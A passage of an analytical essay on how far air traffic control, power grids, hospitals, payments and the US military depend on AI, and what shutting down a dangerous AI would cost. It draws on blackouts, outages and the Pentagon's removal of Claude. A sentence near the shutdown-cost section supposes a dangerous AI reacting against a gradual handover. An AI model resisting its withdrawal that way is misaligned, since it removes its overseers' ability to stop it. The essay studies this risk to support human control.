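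Mike O'Donnell, a former senior FAA official, told Ortutay and Funk that nobody should put too much trust in the AI until it has proved itself "time and time again". This is sensible advice, but a long record of success could also lead to dependence, since people tend to stop checking a tool that keeps being right. The shortage of controllers may add to the temptation to rely on AI. Their union represents about 14,000 controllers, roughly 3,000 of them still in training, and was already calling the shortage a crisis in 2015.

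The FAA's contract with ASI may matter more for dependence than SMART does. It runs for 12 years and is worth $875 million, a figure that some news reports give as the price of SMART alone. The FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026) describes a second system under the same contract, Flow Management Data and Services (FMDS), as the new technological backbone of the command center. According to the FAA's *Flow Management Data and Services (FMDS)*, it will replace the ageing traffic flow system over five years. SMART adds to existing ways of working, whereas FMDS will replace a system the command center cannot do without. The FAA says the scope of FMDS matches the old system's requirements, so the replacement does not by itself mean that an AI will run the airspace. But if the FAA gradually built AI functions into FMDS and retired the old system, it could no longer withdraw the AI simply by ignoring its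 advice.

Airlines also use ASI's software. OPB's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026) reports that dispatchers at Alaska Airlines, who plan and follow flights, were sceptical at first. Bret Peyton of the airline said it took a while to convince them that the software was "a decision-making aid" and would not make strange decisions for them. Some doubt that a tool for one airline's dispatchers can scale up to all US airspace.

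Other countries seem to be further behind. Michael McCormick, a former FAA airspace manager who now teaches at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, told Ortutay and Funk that none of them has a working AI tool like SMART. Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic across much of Europe, is testing a system.

The 2023 AI roadmap from EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, distinguishes assistance to people, teamwork between people and AI, and advanced automation. These levels correspond loosely to the three steps used here. EASA's 2024 guidance covered only the first two. In Britain, the air traffic company NATS has gone further with AI in research than in operations. Its Project Bluebird, with the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, trains AI agents to direct aircraft in a digital copy of British airspace, where they can act alone because mistakes harm nobody.

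### Electricity

Power grids have relied on automation for much longer. Supply has to match demand at every moment, and people are too slow to manage that by hand. Protective relays disconnect a faulty line in a fraction of a second. Software adjusts the output of power stations every few seconds to keep the grid's frequency steady. In the large US electricity markets, a program calculates about every five minutes how much each power station should generate, a process called dispatch. These systems act with little or no human intervention, though operators monitor them, and a modern grid could not run without them. But they follow fixed rules or solve optimization problems, and most use no machine learning.

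Forecasting is the best-established use of AI on the grid. *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (Kroposki, 2025), a set of slides from a US national laboratory, notes that people have used AI in energy systems for decades. As an example of what operators face, the slides give the Texas cold spell of February 2021, when demand reached 69 gigawatts, compared with 57 for a typical winter peak and 67 for an extreme one. A forecasting model has few days like that to learn from, so operators cannot rely on it alone on such days.

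According to *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) by ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, machine learning can give control-room operators real-time recommendations so that they make faster and better-informed decisions. The role is again advisory, and ERCOT is partly describing what the technology could do. Kroposki's slides suggest that operators might want this help because even ordinary weather can set off a great many alarms, and someone has to work out which ones matter.

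PJM, which coordinates the grid in 13 eastern states and Washington, D.C., has been cautious about its own AI trials. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) concludes that AI has enormous potential but that it "will not be fully realized overnight", and lists five things a company needs to deploy AI and keep it working.

Vital services are adopting general-purpose models mainly for paperwork. In April 2025 PJM announced that it would work with Google and Tapestry, another company in Google's parent group, on AI tools for the long queue of power plants waiting to connect to the grid. Engineers have to study how each plant would affect the network, and much of the delay comes from checking applications and assembling data. If such a tool stopped working, the queue would move more slowly, but no one would lose power. The same year, California's grid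 operator planned a pilot of generative AI that summarizes equipment outage reports for its staff. The pilot brings a language model closer to live operations, but staff would still make the decisions.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets the reliability rules for the grid in the United States and much of Canada. Its Critical Infrastructure Protection standards cover the security of systems that directly monitor or control the high-voltage grid. A practitioner's post on Energy Central says that most of these standards predate generative AI and "say nothing at all either for or against it". But a utility must still show that any software it uses in these systems meets the standards. The post also describes a recent discussion in which grid security specialists were no longer asking whether the standards should allow AI in such systems, but how they could.

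### Hospitals, payments and water

By 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had authorized more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI, most of them in radiology. A typical one is advisory and marks a suspicious area on a scan for a radiologist to examine. A few do more, such as a system authorized in 2018 that screens patients for diabetic eye disease without a doctor interpreting the image. Hospitals use general-purpose models largely for writing, such as drafting consultation notes that the doctor then corrects and signs. In this case the AI acts under approval, but the doctor could write the notes without it.

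Payments are the clearest case of machine learning acting alone in a vital service. Banks have used neural networks to detect card fraud since the 1990s, and their systems can refuse a payment in less than a second, before any employee could look at it. A bank that had to switch its model off could probably fall back on simpler rules and accept more fraud or more wrongly refused payments for a while.

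Water companies mostly use older automation. Controllers open valves, run pumps and add chemicals to maintain levels that engineers have set, while machine learning helps predict demand and find leaks.

| Service | Use | Kind of software | Step on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air traffic | SMART and airline dispatch | Probably narrow | Advises |
| Air traffic | Project Bluebird | Narrow | Acts alone, in simulation |
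| Electricity | Frequency control and relays | Older automation | Acts alone |
| Electricity | Forecasts | Narrow | Advises |
| Electricity | Summaries of outage reports (pilot) | General-purpose | Advises |
| Hospitals | Marking scans | Narrow | Advises |
| Hospitals | Drafting notes | General-purpose | Acts under approval |
| Payments | Refusing suspicious payments | Narrow | Acts alone |
| Water | Pumps and valves | Older automation | Acts alone |

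None of the live systems in the table is both general-purpose and able to act alone. The table is far from complete, and utilities have little reason to publicize everything they try, so exceptions may well exist. But the dependence argument applies only to services that rely on a general-purpose model, and most of the uses operators have made public involve other kinds of systems.

### Indirect dependence

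A service can also depend on a general-purpose model that an inspection of its control room would not find. A utility's operators may use only conventional software, but the company that supplies it may write and test the code with a general-purpose model. The utility's security team may use the same model to sort through warnings of possible attacks, and its maintenance planners may use it to decide which transformer to inspect next.

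If somebody shut that model down, the lights would stay on that day. The harm would start small and grow each week, as the supplier fell behind with security updates and the planners missed a transformer that was about to fail. Indirect dependence is therefore less dangerous than direct dependence, because there is time to switch to another model or hire people. The exception is a product that calls on a general-purpose model while it runs. A supplier could add such a feature in an ordinary update, and the control room might not find out until the feature stopped working.

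Shared suppliers can make the problem larger. The software company ASI supplies both the FAA's command center and at least one big airline, so if its engineers could not maintain their software without a particular model, both customers would indirectly depend on that model. Even if ASI's engineers use a model to write code, they may still be able to work without it.

There seems to be little direct evidence of how common indirect dependence is. The best available clue comes from Census Bureau survey figures that Fortune reported in December 2026, in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. More than 60% of computing and publishing firms in the United States use AI, a much higher share than among businesses in general. Companies that write software for vital services are therefore probably more likely to use AI than the services themselves. It is harder to tell how many of these companies could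 manage without AI, because a firm can answer the survey without knowing how it would cope if AI disappeared.

### What adoption figures measure

The Census Bureau estimates that a quarter of all US businesses use AI. Gallup found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, but only 16% used it daily. In a McKinsey survey from August 2026, 37% of companies reported that AI had any effect on their operating profit.

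These figures measure use and are a poor guide to dependence, which they can make look more or less common than it is. A bakery that writes advertisements with a chatbot counts as a business that uses AI, and so does a power company that could not balance its grid without a model. A survey that counts businesses can give the two equal weight, although only the power company could black out a city. It could also miss a water company that uses no AI itself but buys all its software from a supplier that does.

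Measuring dependence would mean asking each operator how long it could keep its service running without a given AI system, and how much of the system's work its fallback could do. If 90% of hospitals used AI to draft notes but all of them could go back to typing within an hour, adoption would be very high and dependence close to zero. A payment network that used a general-purpose model and had no other way to approve transactions would be severely dependent on it, even if no other network used one.

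### Does AI run these services?

Whether vital services already rely on AI depends on what "AI" means. If it includes any automation, they do, because software has run the fastest parts of the power grid for decades and turning all of it off would be disastrous. If it means machine learning, they do for a few tasks, such as refusing card payments. If it means general-purpose models, the published evidence suggests that they mostly did not in late 2026, at least for direct control. In the United States, controllers still separate the aircraft and can reject SMART's advice, so AI does not run air traffic control there.

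Vital services could come to depend on AI without any announcement that an AI had taken over. SMART could officially remain an adviser while local managers accepted all its recommendations within seconds. The FAA could detect this by publishing how often managers reject the advice and how long they take to decide. Staffing plans would be another sign. An operator that hired fewer specialists because AI did part of their work would lose some of its ability to work without AI, whatever its officials said about keeping humans in charge. A regulator that let a general-purpose model send commands to equipment without human approval would move it to the last step of the scale.

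The most direct test of dependence would be to switch a tool off for a day, at a quiet time, and compare the service with its performance before the tool was introduced. If the FAA switched off SMART and delays returned to their August 2026 level, losing the tool would be only an inconvenience. If delays were much worse than in August, with similar weather and traffic, FAA staff would probably have lost some of their ability to work without it.

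## What happens when a vital service stops?

No operator has yet had to stop a general-purpose AI that was running a vital service, so nobody knows from experience how much damage that would do. But terrorism, a strike, software faults and cold weather have interrupted air traffic or electricity, and official inquiries have measured much of the damage. The harm depended heavily on whether the service had a safe state.

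Air traffic can stop safely, because aircraft can land and stay on the ground for days without danger to anyone on board, but a power grid has no such safe stopped state. Supply has to match demand every second, and if too many power stations drop out, the remaining generators slow down and the frequency of the current falls. Equipment then disconnects to protect itself, which can make the shortage worse. Operators can sometimes save the grid by cutting off some customers, but after a complete collapse they have to restart it in stages. Meanwhile, people who need electricity to breathe, keep warm or call an ambulance must manage without it.

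The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 developed in less than half a minute. According to ENTSO-E (2025), the association of European grid operators, generators in southern Spain began to disconnect at 12:32:57, and by 12:33:24 the Spanish and Portuguese systems had collapsed completely. High voltage was making generators disconnect, which pushed the voltage up further. Automatic systems cut off customers, but ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) concludes that this could not stop a collapse caused by excessive voltage. Shunt reactors lower the voltage, but Spain's grid operator had connected only about 58% of their capacity, and staff did not have time to switch on the rest by hand.

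### Restarting a dead grid

Most large power stations need electricity to start, because their pumps, fans and control systems have to run first. A black start is a way of restarting a grid without any power from outside. CSN's *Summary Report on the Events and Actions of the NPPs* (2026), by Spain's nuclear regulator, outlines the method that the country's grid operator followed. In general, it works like this:

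1. Operators open switches across the network, so that a line coming back to life does not have to supply a whole city at once.
2. They start power stations that can run without an outside supply, usually hydroelectric ones. Letting water into a turbine takes little power, and a battery or small diesel generator can provide it.
3. These stations energize the lines around them, creating small "islands" of working grid. The islands supply larger stations, such as gas plants, which can then start too.
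4. Operators reconnect customers in blocks and add enough generation to match each block. If they get the balance wrong, the island can collapse and they have to begin again.
5. Once two islands are stable, operators match their frequency and voltage and join them together. They repeat this until there is a single grid again.

*Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025) explains that Spain began its restart with power from France and Morocco and later added black starts at its own plants. The first line from France was live again 11 minutes after the collapse. By 15:30, Spain had eight electrical islands, according to Power Peak Digest. Portugal had to rely on its own two black-start plants, which started successfully only at 16:11 and 17:26, after earlier attempts had failed. The Portuguese transmission grid was fully restored at 00:22 the next day, and the Spanish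 one at about 04:00.

The Spanish government's *Informe no confidencial Comite de analisis 28A* says this restart won international recognition for its speed, but it still went wrong in several places. Some plants that were required to start by themselves could not do so stably and had to wait for power from elsewhere. Distribution companies could not operate some substations remotely, so they sent crews to work the switches by hand, and poor telecommunications made the crews harder to reach. CSN adds that operators often had to repeat steps because their procedures were written for a local failure with a working grid nearby.

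An AI that ran the grid would presumably also run much of the restart, when operators have to make the most decisions in the least time. If they had turned the AI off, they would need telephones that worked without the grid and people who knew how to restart it.

### Stopping and slowing air traffic

On the morning of 11 September 2001, shortly after a hijacked aircraft hit the Pentagon, the FAA began the first unplanned shutdown of US airspace. It ordered every aircraft to land at the nearest airport as soon as practical, when more than 4,500 were in the air (National Archives, *Shutting Down the Sky*, 2021). The 9/11 Commission found that they "soon landed without incident" (reproduced by 911plus). The last civilian flight had landed by 2:07 p.m. (AIN, 2007), although the FAA let medical, military and police flights continue. The government reopened the airspace at 11 a.m. on 13 September,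 about two days after closing it (AIN, *Shutdown of National Airspace System Was 'Organized Mayhem'*, 2001). Congress later gave airlines $5 billion in compensation, but that also covered the slump in flying that followed, so it overstates the cost of the closure.

This shutdown of air traffic is the best example of a society deliberately stopping a vital service at almost no notice. It is less useful as an example of stopping the system that runs the service, because thousands of controllers with working radar and radios guided the aircraft down. Air traffic is safe once every aircraft has landed, but getting there takes a working control system. If an AI had been separating those aircraft and somebody had cut it off at 9:45, the FAA would have needed another way to land them.

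On 3 August 1981, about 11,400 of the FAA's 17,272 air traffic controllers went on strike. *Air Traffic Control System*, a special investigation report by the National Transportation Safety Board, found that the system could still handle 75% to 83% of the airline traffic scheduled before the strike. Under a contingency plan, the FAA used supervisors, military controllers and the controllers who had stayed at work, and airlines cut their flights at busy airports.

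The government dismissed the strikers, so the FAA had to train replacements. The agency lifted the last special restrictions only in the spring of 1984, according to *The Professional Air Traffic Controllers Organization (PATCO) Strike* (2012). *Aviation Safety* (1986), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that two years later there were still fewer controllers than before the strike, and far fewer fully qualified ones. Flights continued after the country lost two thirds of its controllers, but rebuilding the workforce took years.

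On 28 August 2023, the software that processes flight plans for NATS, Britain's air traffic control provider, received a plan it could not process because two distant waypoints on the route had the same name. The system shut itself down for safety, and staff had to process plans manually (ADS's *CAA to launch independent review of NATS technical issue* (2023)). The backup used the same logic as the main system and failed in the same way within seconds. A second copy of an AI model might fail as a backup for the same reason.

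CAA's *Aviation regulator publishes Independent Review* estimates that the August 2023 UK air traffic control failure affected more than 700,000 passengers, 300,000 of them through cancellations. The transport secretary put the total cost at £75 million to £100 million (Travel Weekly's *Report issued into August 2023 bank holiday air traffic control meltdown*). The previous transport secretary had said there were no safety issues (International Airport Review's *UK Civil Aviation Authority to launch independent review of NATS technical failure* (2023)). Much of the delay was avoidable, because NATS waited more than four hours before asking the system's manufacturer for help, and the manufacturer then found a solution within 30 minutes (Classic FM). Recovery depended on reaching someone who understood the software.

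### Blackouts

Electricity failures have been much more dangerous. On 14 August 2003 a blackout affected about 50 million people in the north-eastern and midwestern United States and Ontario. Some Americans had no power for two days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Causes of the August 14th Blackout in the United States and Canada* (2003). In *Network reliability*, the economist Lynne Kiesling cites the task force's estimate of $4 billion to $10 billion in US losses. She also notes that the failure built up over three hours. For part of that time, operators at an Ohio utility did not know their alarm software had stopped working, and took the lack of alarms to mean that all was well.

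In Texas in February 2021, grid operators deliberately cut off customers to prevent a collapse of the grid. Cold weather had stopped an average of 34,000 megawatts of generation, nearly half of the state's record winter demand, for more than two days (FERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages* (2021)). ERCOT ordered 20,000 megawatts of blackouts, which left more than 4.5 million people without power, some for as long as four days, according to the federal report quoted in American City & County's *Federal report highlights Texas grid failures*. Some of the cuts hit gas facilities that supplied power stations, which made the shortage worse.

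Texas health officials attributed 246 deaths to the storm, most from exposure to cold, and economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas put its cost at $80 billion to $130 billion. Both figures include harm that the weather would have done without the power cuts. Still, the cuts saved the grid from a black start, which could have left the whole state in the cold for much longer. The operators accepted a serious and immediate harm to avoid a larger one that had not yet happened. The dependence argument suggests that people would find this very hard, but these operators did it within minutes. However, they had a rule for when to act, the authority to follow it, and a frequency meter that made the danger hard to dispute.

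The Iberian blackout lasted about ten hours for many people and came in mild weather. Authorities reported eight deaths, four of them from causes such as fumes and fires after households used generators, heaters or candles. To find out whether the blackout had killed others less directly, Konstantinoudis and Riou compared deaths with the number expected from previous years (*Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, 2026). In Spain they found about 167 extra deaths over three days, with a plausible range of 28 to 300, mainly among women aged 85 and over. They found no clear increase in Portugal, or in either country over the whole week. Some of those who died may have been so frail that the blackout brought their deaths forward by only a few days. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez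 and colleagues, 2025) had earlier estimated 147 extra deaths, a 4.2% increase, but its range included zero.

Equipment that did not need the grid saved lives. When Spain's seven nuclear reactors lost outside power, diesel generators started and kept their safety systems running until it returned 5 to 15 hours later. One generator at the Trillo plant failed to start, and another took over automatically.

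The ambulance services were less well prepared, and none had a plan for a blackout, according to *Blackout in Spain* (Castro-Delgado, Azeli and colleagues, 2025). Mobile phone masts failed as their batteries ran down, and in some areas people could not get through to the emergency number. Some services still had older radios as a fallback, but staff rarely used them and often did not know how they worked. Bainbridge described this loss of skill in 1983. At least one patient died at home when a ventilator lost power.

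Estimates of the blackout's financial damage differ by a factor of four. Spain's main business lobby expected a loss of €1.6 billion, or 0.1% of GDP (Reuters' *Post-blackout in Spain and Portugal, companies count the cost*). An estimate in Crónica Económica covered only household spending and came to less than €400 million, because people made more than half of their missed purchases over the next few days. CaixaBank Research found that online spending fell even in parts of Spain that still had electricity, probably because the servers were on the mainland.

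### One update on 8.5 million computers

A shutdown would stop an AI everywhere at once. The closest precedent is the outage of July 2024, when CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines, hospitals, banks and emergency call centres lost the use of computers on the same morning, although most of them were connected only by a shared supplier.

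CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. But computers that could not start were unable to download the correction, so technicians had to repair many of them one at a time. Most were working again within a week or so. Hospitals went back to paper and postponed operations, while Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and estimated its loss at $500 million. There was no official inquiry like those into the blackouts, so the best-known estimate of the wider cost, $5.4 billion for the largest US companies, comes from the insurance firm Parametrix.

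| Case | What stopped | Planned? | How long | Fallback | Known cost | Known deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US strike, 1981 | Two thirds of controllers | FAA had a contingency plan | Restrictions until 1984 | Supervisors, military and remaining controllers | 17–25% of airline capacity at first | — |
| US airspace, 2001 | Nearly all civil flights | Deliberate, but improvised | About 2 days | Aircraft on the ground | Under $5 billion in compensation | None while landing |
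| North America, 2003 | Power for 50 million people | No | Up to 2 days, longer in Ontario | Local generators | $4–10 billion (US) | Sharp rise |
| Texas, 2021 | Power for over 4.5 million people | Deliberate, in an emergency | Up to 4 days | Rest of the grid | $80–130 billion (whole storm) | 246 (whole storm) |
| UK flight plans, 2023 | Automatic processing | No | Less than a day | Manual processing | £75–100 million | None |
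| CrowdStrike, 2024 | 8.5 million computers | No | Hours to days | Paper and manual repair | $5.4 billion (large US companies) | — |
| Iberia, 2025 | Power in mainland Spain and Portugal | No | About 10 hours | Generators, batteries and neighbouring grids | €0.4–1.6 billion (Spain) | 8 reported, about 167 extra in Spain |

### What would stopping an AI cost?

These cases give very rough values for C, the cost of stopping. The British failure cost about £110 to £140 per affected passenger. About 3 million people fly in the United States each day, so at the same rate, stopping all flights there would cost roughly $400 million to $550 million a day, or about $1 billion for a two-day closure. If the AI might do $1 trillion of damage, stopping it would be worthwhile even if we thought the chance of that damage was only 0.1%.

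A long period of reduced service could be far more expensive. If the same cost per passenger applied to the 17% to 25% of traffic that the system could not handle after the 1981 strike, the total would be $25 billion to $50 billion a year. That estimate is surely too high, since airlines and passengers can plan around a shortage they know about, but it suggests that how long a stoppage lasts may matter more than how much of the service stops.

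Suppose that stopping an AI blacked out the whole United States for as long as the 2003 blackout lasted. That blackout affected about 40 million Americans. Scaling its US losses up to today's national population and prices gives $60 billion to $150 billion.

Deaths are harder to predict. A rise of 4.2% for three days, as in the earlier Spanish estimate, would mean about 1,000 extra deaths. Konstantinoudis and Riou cite a study that linked the 2003 blackout to a 122% rise in accidental deaths and a 25% rise in other deaths. If the same increases happened across the country for two days, about 5,000 more people would die. At $10 million per life, the total cost would be roughly $70 billion to $200 billion, and the threshold would be 7% to 20%.

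Officials would find it agonizing to shut down the system if doing so caused a two-day national blackout, and many would probably wait for more evidence. That supports the argument that dependence could make the system impossible to turn off, although such a blackout would be far less severe than the collapse of civilization.

The estimate could be much too high, because stopping an AI need not cause a blackout. In a planned withdrawal, operators could choose a mild night, bring in extra staff and hand over one region at a time. Operators had no such chance in any of the blackouts in the table. But if people feared that the AI would react to a gradual handover, they might have to cut it off without warning, and the result could be much more like the Iberian blackout.

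### When the old system cannot come back

In nearly all these cases, the old way of working still existed. American controllers went back to the same screens two days after the airspace closed. NATS restarted its software, and the Iberian power stations and lines were mostly undamaged. People only had to get through a few hours or days until the normal system returned.

If people shut down an AI because it was dangerous, it would have to stay off. The interruption would last until people built a replacement or relearned how to work without one, which could take far longer than a black start. If the AI had also designed the current equipment or written its control software, there might be no old system to go back to. Hospital generators and phone batteries cover short outages, and they would not help much if the power were out for months.

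The 1981 US air traffic controllers' strike is the most useful comparison, even though it involved no machine failure. The government decided not to take the strikers back, as it might decide never to restart an AI. Air traffic continued at around 80% of its previous level because thousands of supervisors and other controllers still knew how to direct aircraft, and their radar and computers still worked. If an AI had done the job for 20 years, there might be no people with those skills and no working equipment for them to use.

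## What happens when an AI system already in use is withdrawn?

Several times since 2023, governments and companies have withdrawn AI systems that people were using at work. None of these systems ran a power grid or directed air traffic, so their removal did far less harm than a blackout. But these cases are better evidence than blackouts of how people react to losing an AI. People may find that they have lost the skill to work without it. They may also switch to another model, get around the ban, or campaign to have the system restored.

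People can depend on one particular model or on AI in general. An analyst who could do the same work tomorrow with a rival company's model hardly depends on the model she uses now. But if she can no longer do the work without AI, giving up every model would be very hard, even though she could easily replace any one of them. Nearly every withdrawal so far has left people free to use something else.

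### The order to stop using Claude

The largest withdrawal began on 27 February 2026, when President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the products of Anthropic, which makes the general-purpose model Claude. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Until recently, it had been the only AI model authorized in classified settings, according to Fortune (2026). The military used it to analyse intelligence through a system called Maven (BBC News Mundo, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, 2026).

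In the contract dispute, the Pentagon wanted permission to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how, on 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would declare the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from the military and its partners. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions, on the grounds that it was essential to national security. It is hard to see how both measures could be appropriate for the same product, and the second threat suggests that the Pentagon expected Claude to be difficult to replace.

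Trump told most agencies to stop using the model immediately but gave the Pentagon and similar users six months. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic.

Civilian agencies acted within hours or days. The General Services Administration suspended Claude on a shared government AI platform the same day, and the government's personnel office blocked it. The Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. The health department told employees on 2 March to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which suggests it did not already have a list of either. The National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause any work it funded that used Anthropic's AI.

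The agencies later told the court that they were only doing "internal IT housekeeping, choosing amongst optional AI models". This description helped their legal case, so it may understate the disruption. Still, an agency that can drop a tool in an afternoon probably doesn't depend on it much. The test was also short, because Judge Rita Lin blocked the orders on 26 March, four weeks after they began.

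Contractors had more trouble. Ten defence start-ups backed by one investment firm stopped using Claude for defence work and began replacing it, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. Trade associations told Judge Lin that their members' workflows had been "thrown into disarray" and that some would have to re-engineer products they sold to the government. The order also reached firms that never dealt with the Pentagon directly. In April, the weapons maker General Atomics used its *GA Supplier Notification Regarding Anthropic* (2026) to tell suppliers to comply. So some of the Pentagon's dependence on Claude was probably indirect.

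### Claude in the Iran war

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran the day after Trump's order, and the military kept using Claude. A Pentagon memo in early March gave units 180 days to remove it. According to CBS News, the memo covered systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) reports that units could apply to keep Claude for longer, but only for critical operations "where no viable alternative exists".

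In mid-March the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to start moving off the Anthropic products in use in Iran operations (Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026)). Some of the delay came from users' reluctance to switch. Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) describes staff and contractors who thought Claude was better than the alternatives, some of whom were stalling while others prepared to go back to it once the dispute was over. Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months* expected a long wait because Claude was often built into other systems, which engineers would have to rework and recertify under strict security rules.

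The war also raised the question of how much people relied on the AI's output. One American strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) describes press reports that cited US officials and blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir, whose Maven system reportedly ran Claude at the time, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what part Claude had played, if any. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. If officers did approve targets without checking them properly, changing the model would not correct that dependence on AI.

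### Seven months to replace one model

The removal deadline moved twice, from 27 August under Hegseth's six months to 2 September under the March memo's 180 days, and then to 29 September. Breaking Defense (2026) obtained the memo behind the last change, which was dated 2 April and restarted the 180 days. The new memo was almost identical to the March one but no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk". Because it came a week after Judge Lin's injunction, the lawsuit may explain the later date better than any engineering problem does.

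Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the change, said that by 10 September about 90% of the Pentagon's classified work had moved to other models, and that the work in Maven had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). BBC News Mundo reported in early October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools. Replacing a model embedded in classified systems therefore took about seven months in wartime, much less than the 18 months that Capacity's report had suggested it could take.

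There may be an exception at the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department. In June a presidential memorandum allowed a waiver for Claude Mythos, a more advanced Anthropic model that the agency was using, according to Breaking Defense. It is unclear whether the agency was still using Mythos in October, but the memorandum had allowed a waiver for the Anthropic model that the government would have found hardest to match from another company.

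How well the replacements work is also uncertain. Michael, who was defending his own policy, said the change had "been great", that Maven's users liked newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT much better than Claude, and that xAI's Grok was faster than both. Another official told Vincent that Claude on a home computer could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. But the official mostly blamed restrictions on the government platform, such as being unable to build agents, so this isn't a fair comparison of the models either.

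Users also have to learn a new model's mistakes. People who have used Claude for months know which of its answers to double-check. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* quotes a researcher, Kahn, who worries that they will keep looking for Claude's errors while the replacement makes different ones. The Pentagon declined to discuss the details of the transition with the magazine. Outsiders can tell how long the change took, but without figures for speed and accuracy before and after it, they cannot tell how much the work suffered.

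### What the courts decided

Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August, finding that the government had punished the company for criticizing it. A federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one on 25 September. The decisions concern designations under different laws, and ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) notes that Lin's ruling remained in effect. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The litigation did not keep Claude in military use, because Lin's injunction had left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

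The cases show how dependence on a system can become a reason to remove it. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. Lin found it undisputed that the company could not "access, alter, or shut down" a model once the Pentagon had it. But the Pentagon would need new versions trained by Anthropic, and the appeals court said the Pentagon could not use AI systems "trapped in amber" (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026)). The majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and ruining an operation (quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)). On this reasoning, relying more on Claude increased the military's risk from a supplier it did not trust.

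The dependence argument usually predicts the opposite, that reliance will protect a system from removal. This case may have differed because several other companies wanted the Pentagon's business. Fear of an imminent catastrophe was also not the reason for withdrawing Claude. The government conceded in Lin's court that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, so the case is evidence about how hard it is to replace a model, not about whether officials would recognize a dangerous one.

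### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Italy had an earlier and much shorter withdrawal, and its effects were measured better. On 31 March 2023 the country's data protection authority announced that OpenAI had to stop processing Italians' data. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after making changes the authority had asked for.

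The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), measured the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared the change in Italy with the change in other European countries over the same days, to cancel out anything that affected programmers everywhere. Output in Italy fell by about 50% in the first two working days after Italy banned ChatGPT, then recovered while the ban was still in place.

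Using data on searches and internet traffic, Kreitmeir and Raschky found that Italians quickly made more use of tools for getting round internet restrictions, such as Tor, which hides where a user is. Some programmers probably had ChatGPT back by Wednesday, so the recovery does not prove that programmers could work just as well without it. The initial drop may also partly reflect time spent looking for a way round the block. ChatGPT was only four months old, so it would be surprising if half of all professional programming in Italy already relied on it.

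*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), a later paper by the same economists, gives reason to treat the 50% figure with caution. It uses daily data on more than 36,000 GitHub users and measures both the quantity and quality of their code. After the ban, less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more and better code, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. These results are hard to reconcile with a general collapse in output. They may mean that beginners had been using ChatGPT badly, or simply that a few days of output on GitHub are a noisy measure of how much work people do.

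### Outages

Nobody times an AI service's breakdown around what its users are doing, so economists can treat an outage of a few hours as a natural experiment. They can compare people's work while the AI is unavailable with their work shortly before and after.

Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao found in *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?* (2025) that stock trading volume fell during ChatGPT outages, especially in shares of companies with fresh news. Some investors had evidently been using ChatGPT to interpret the news, and not all of them found a substitute before the service returned. But an investor who waits two hours for ChatGPT may only be postponing a trade, so the result is better evidence that investors use ChatGPT than that they could not manage without it.

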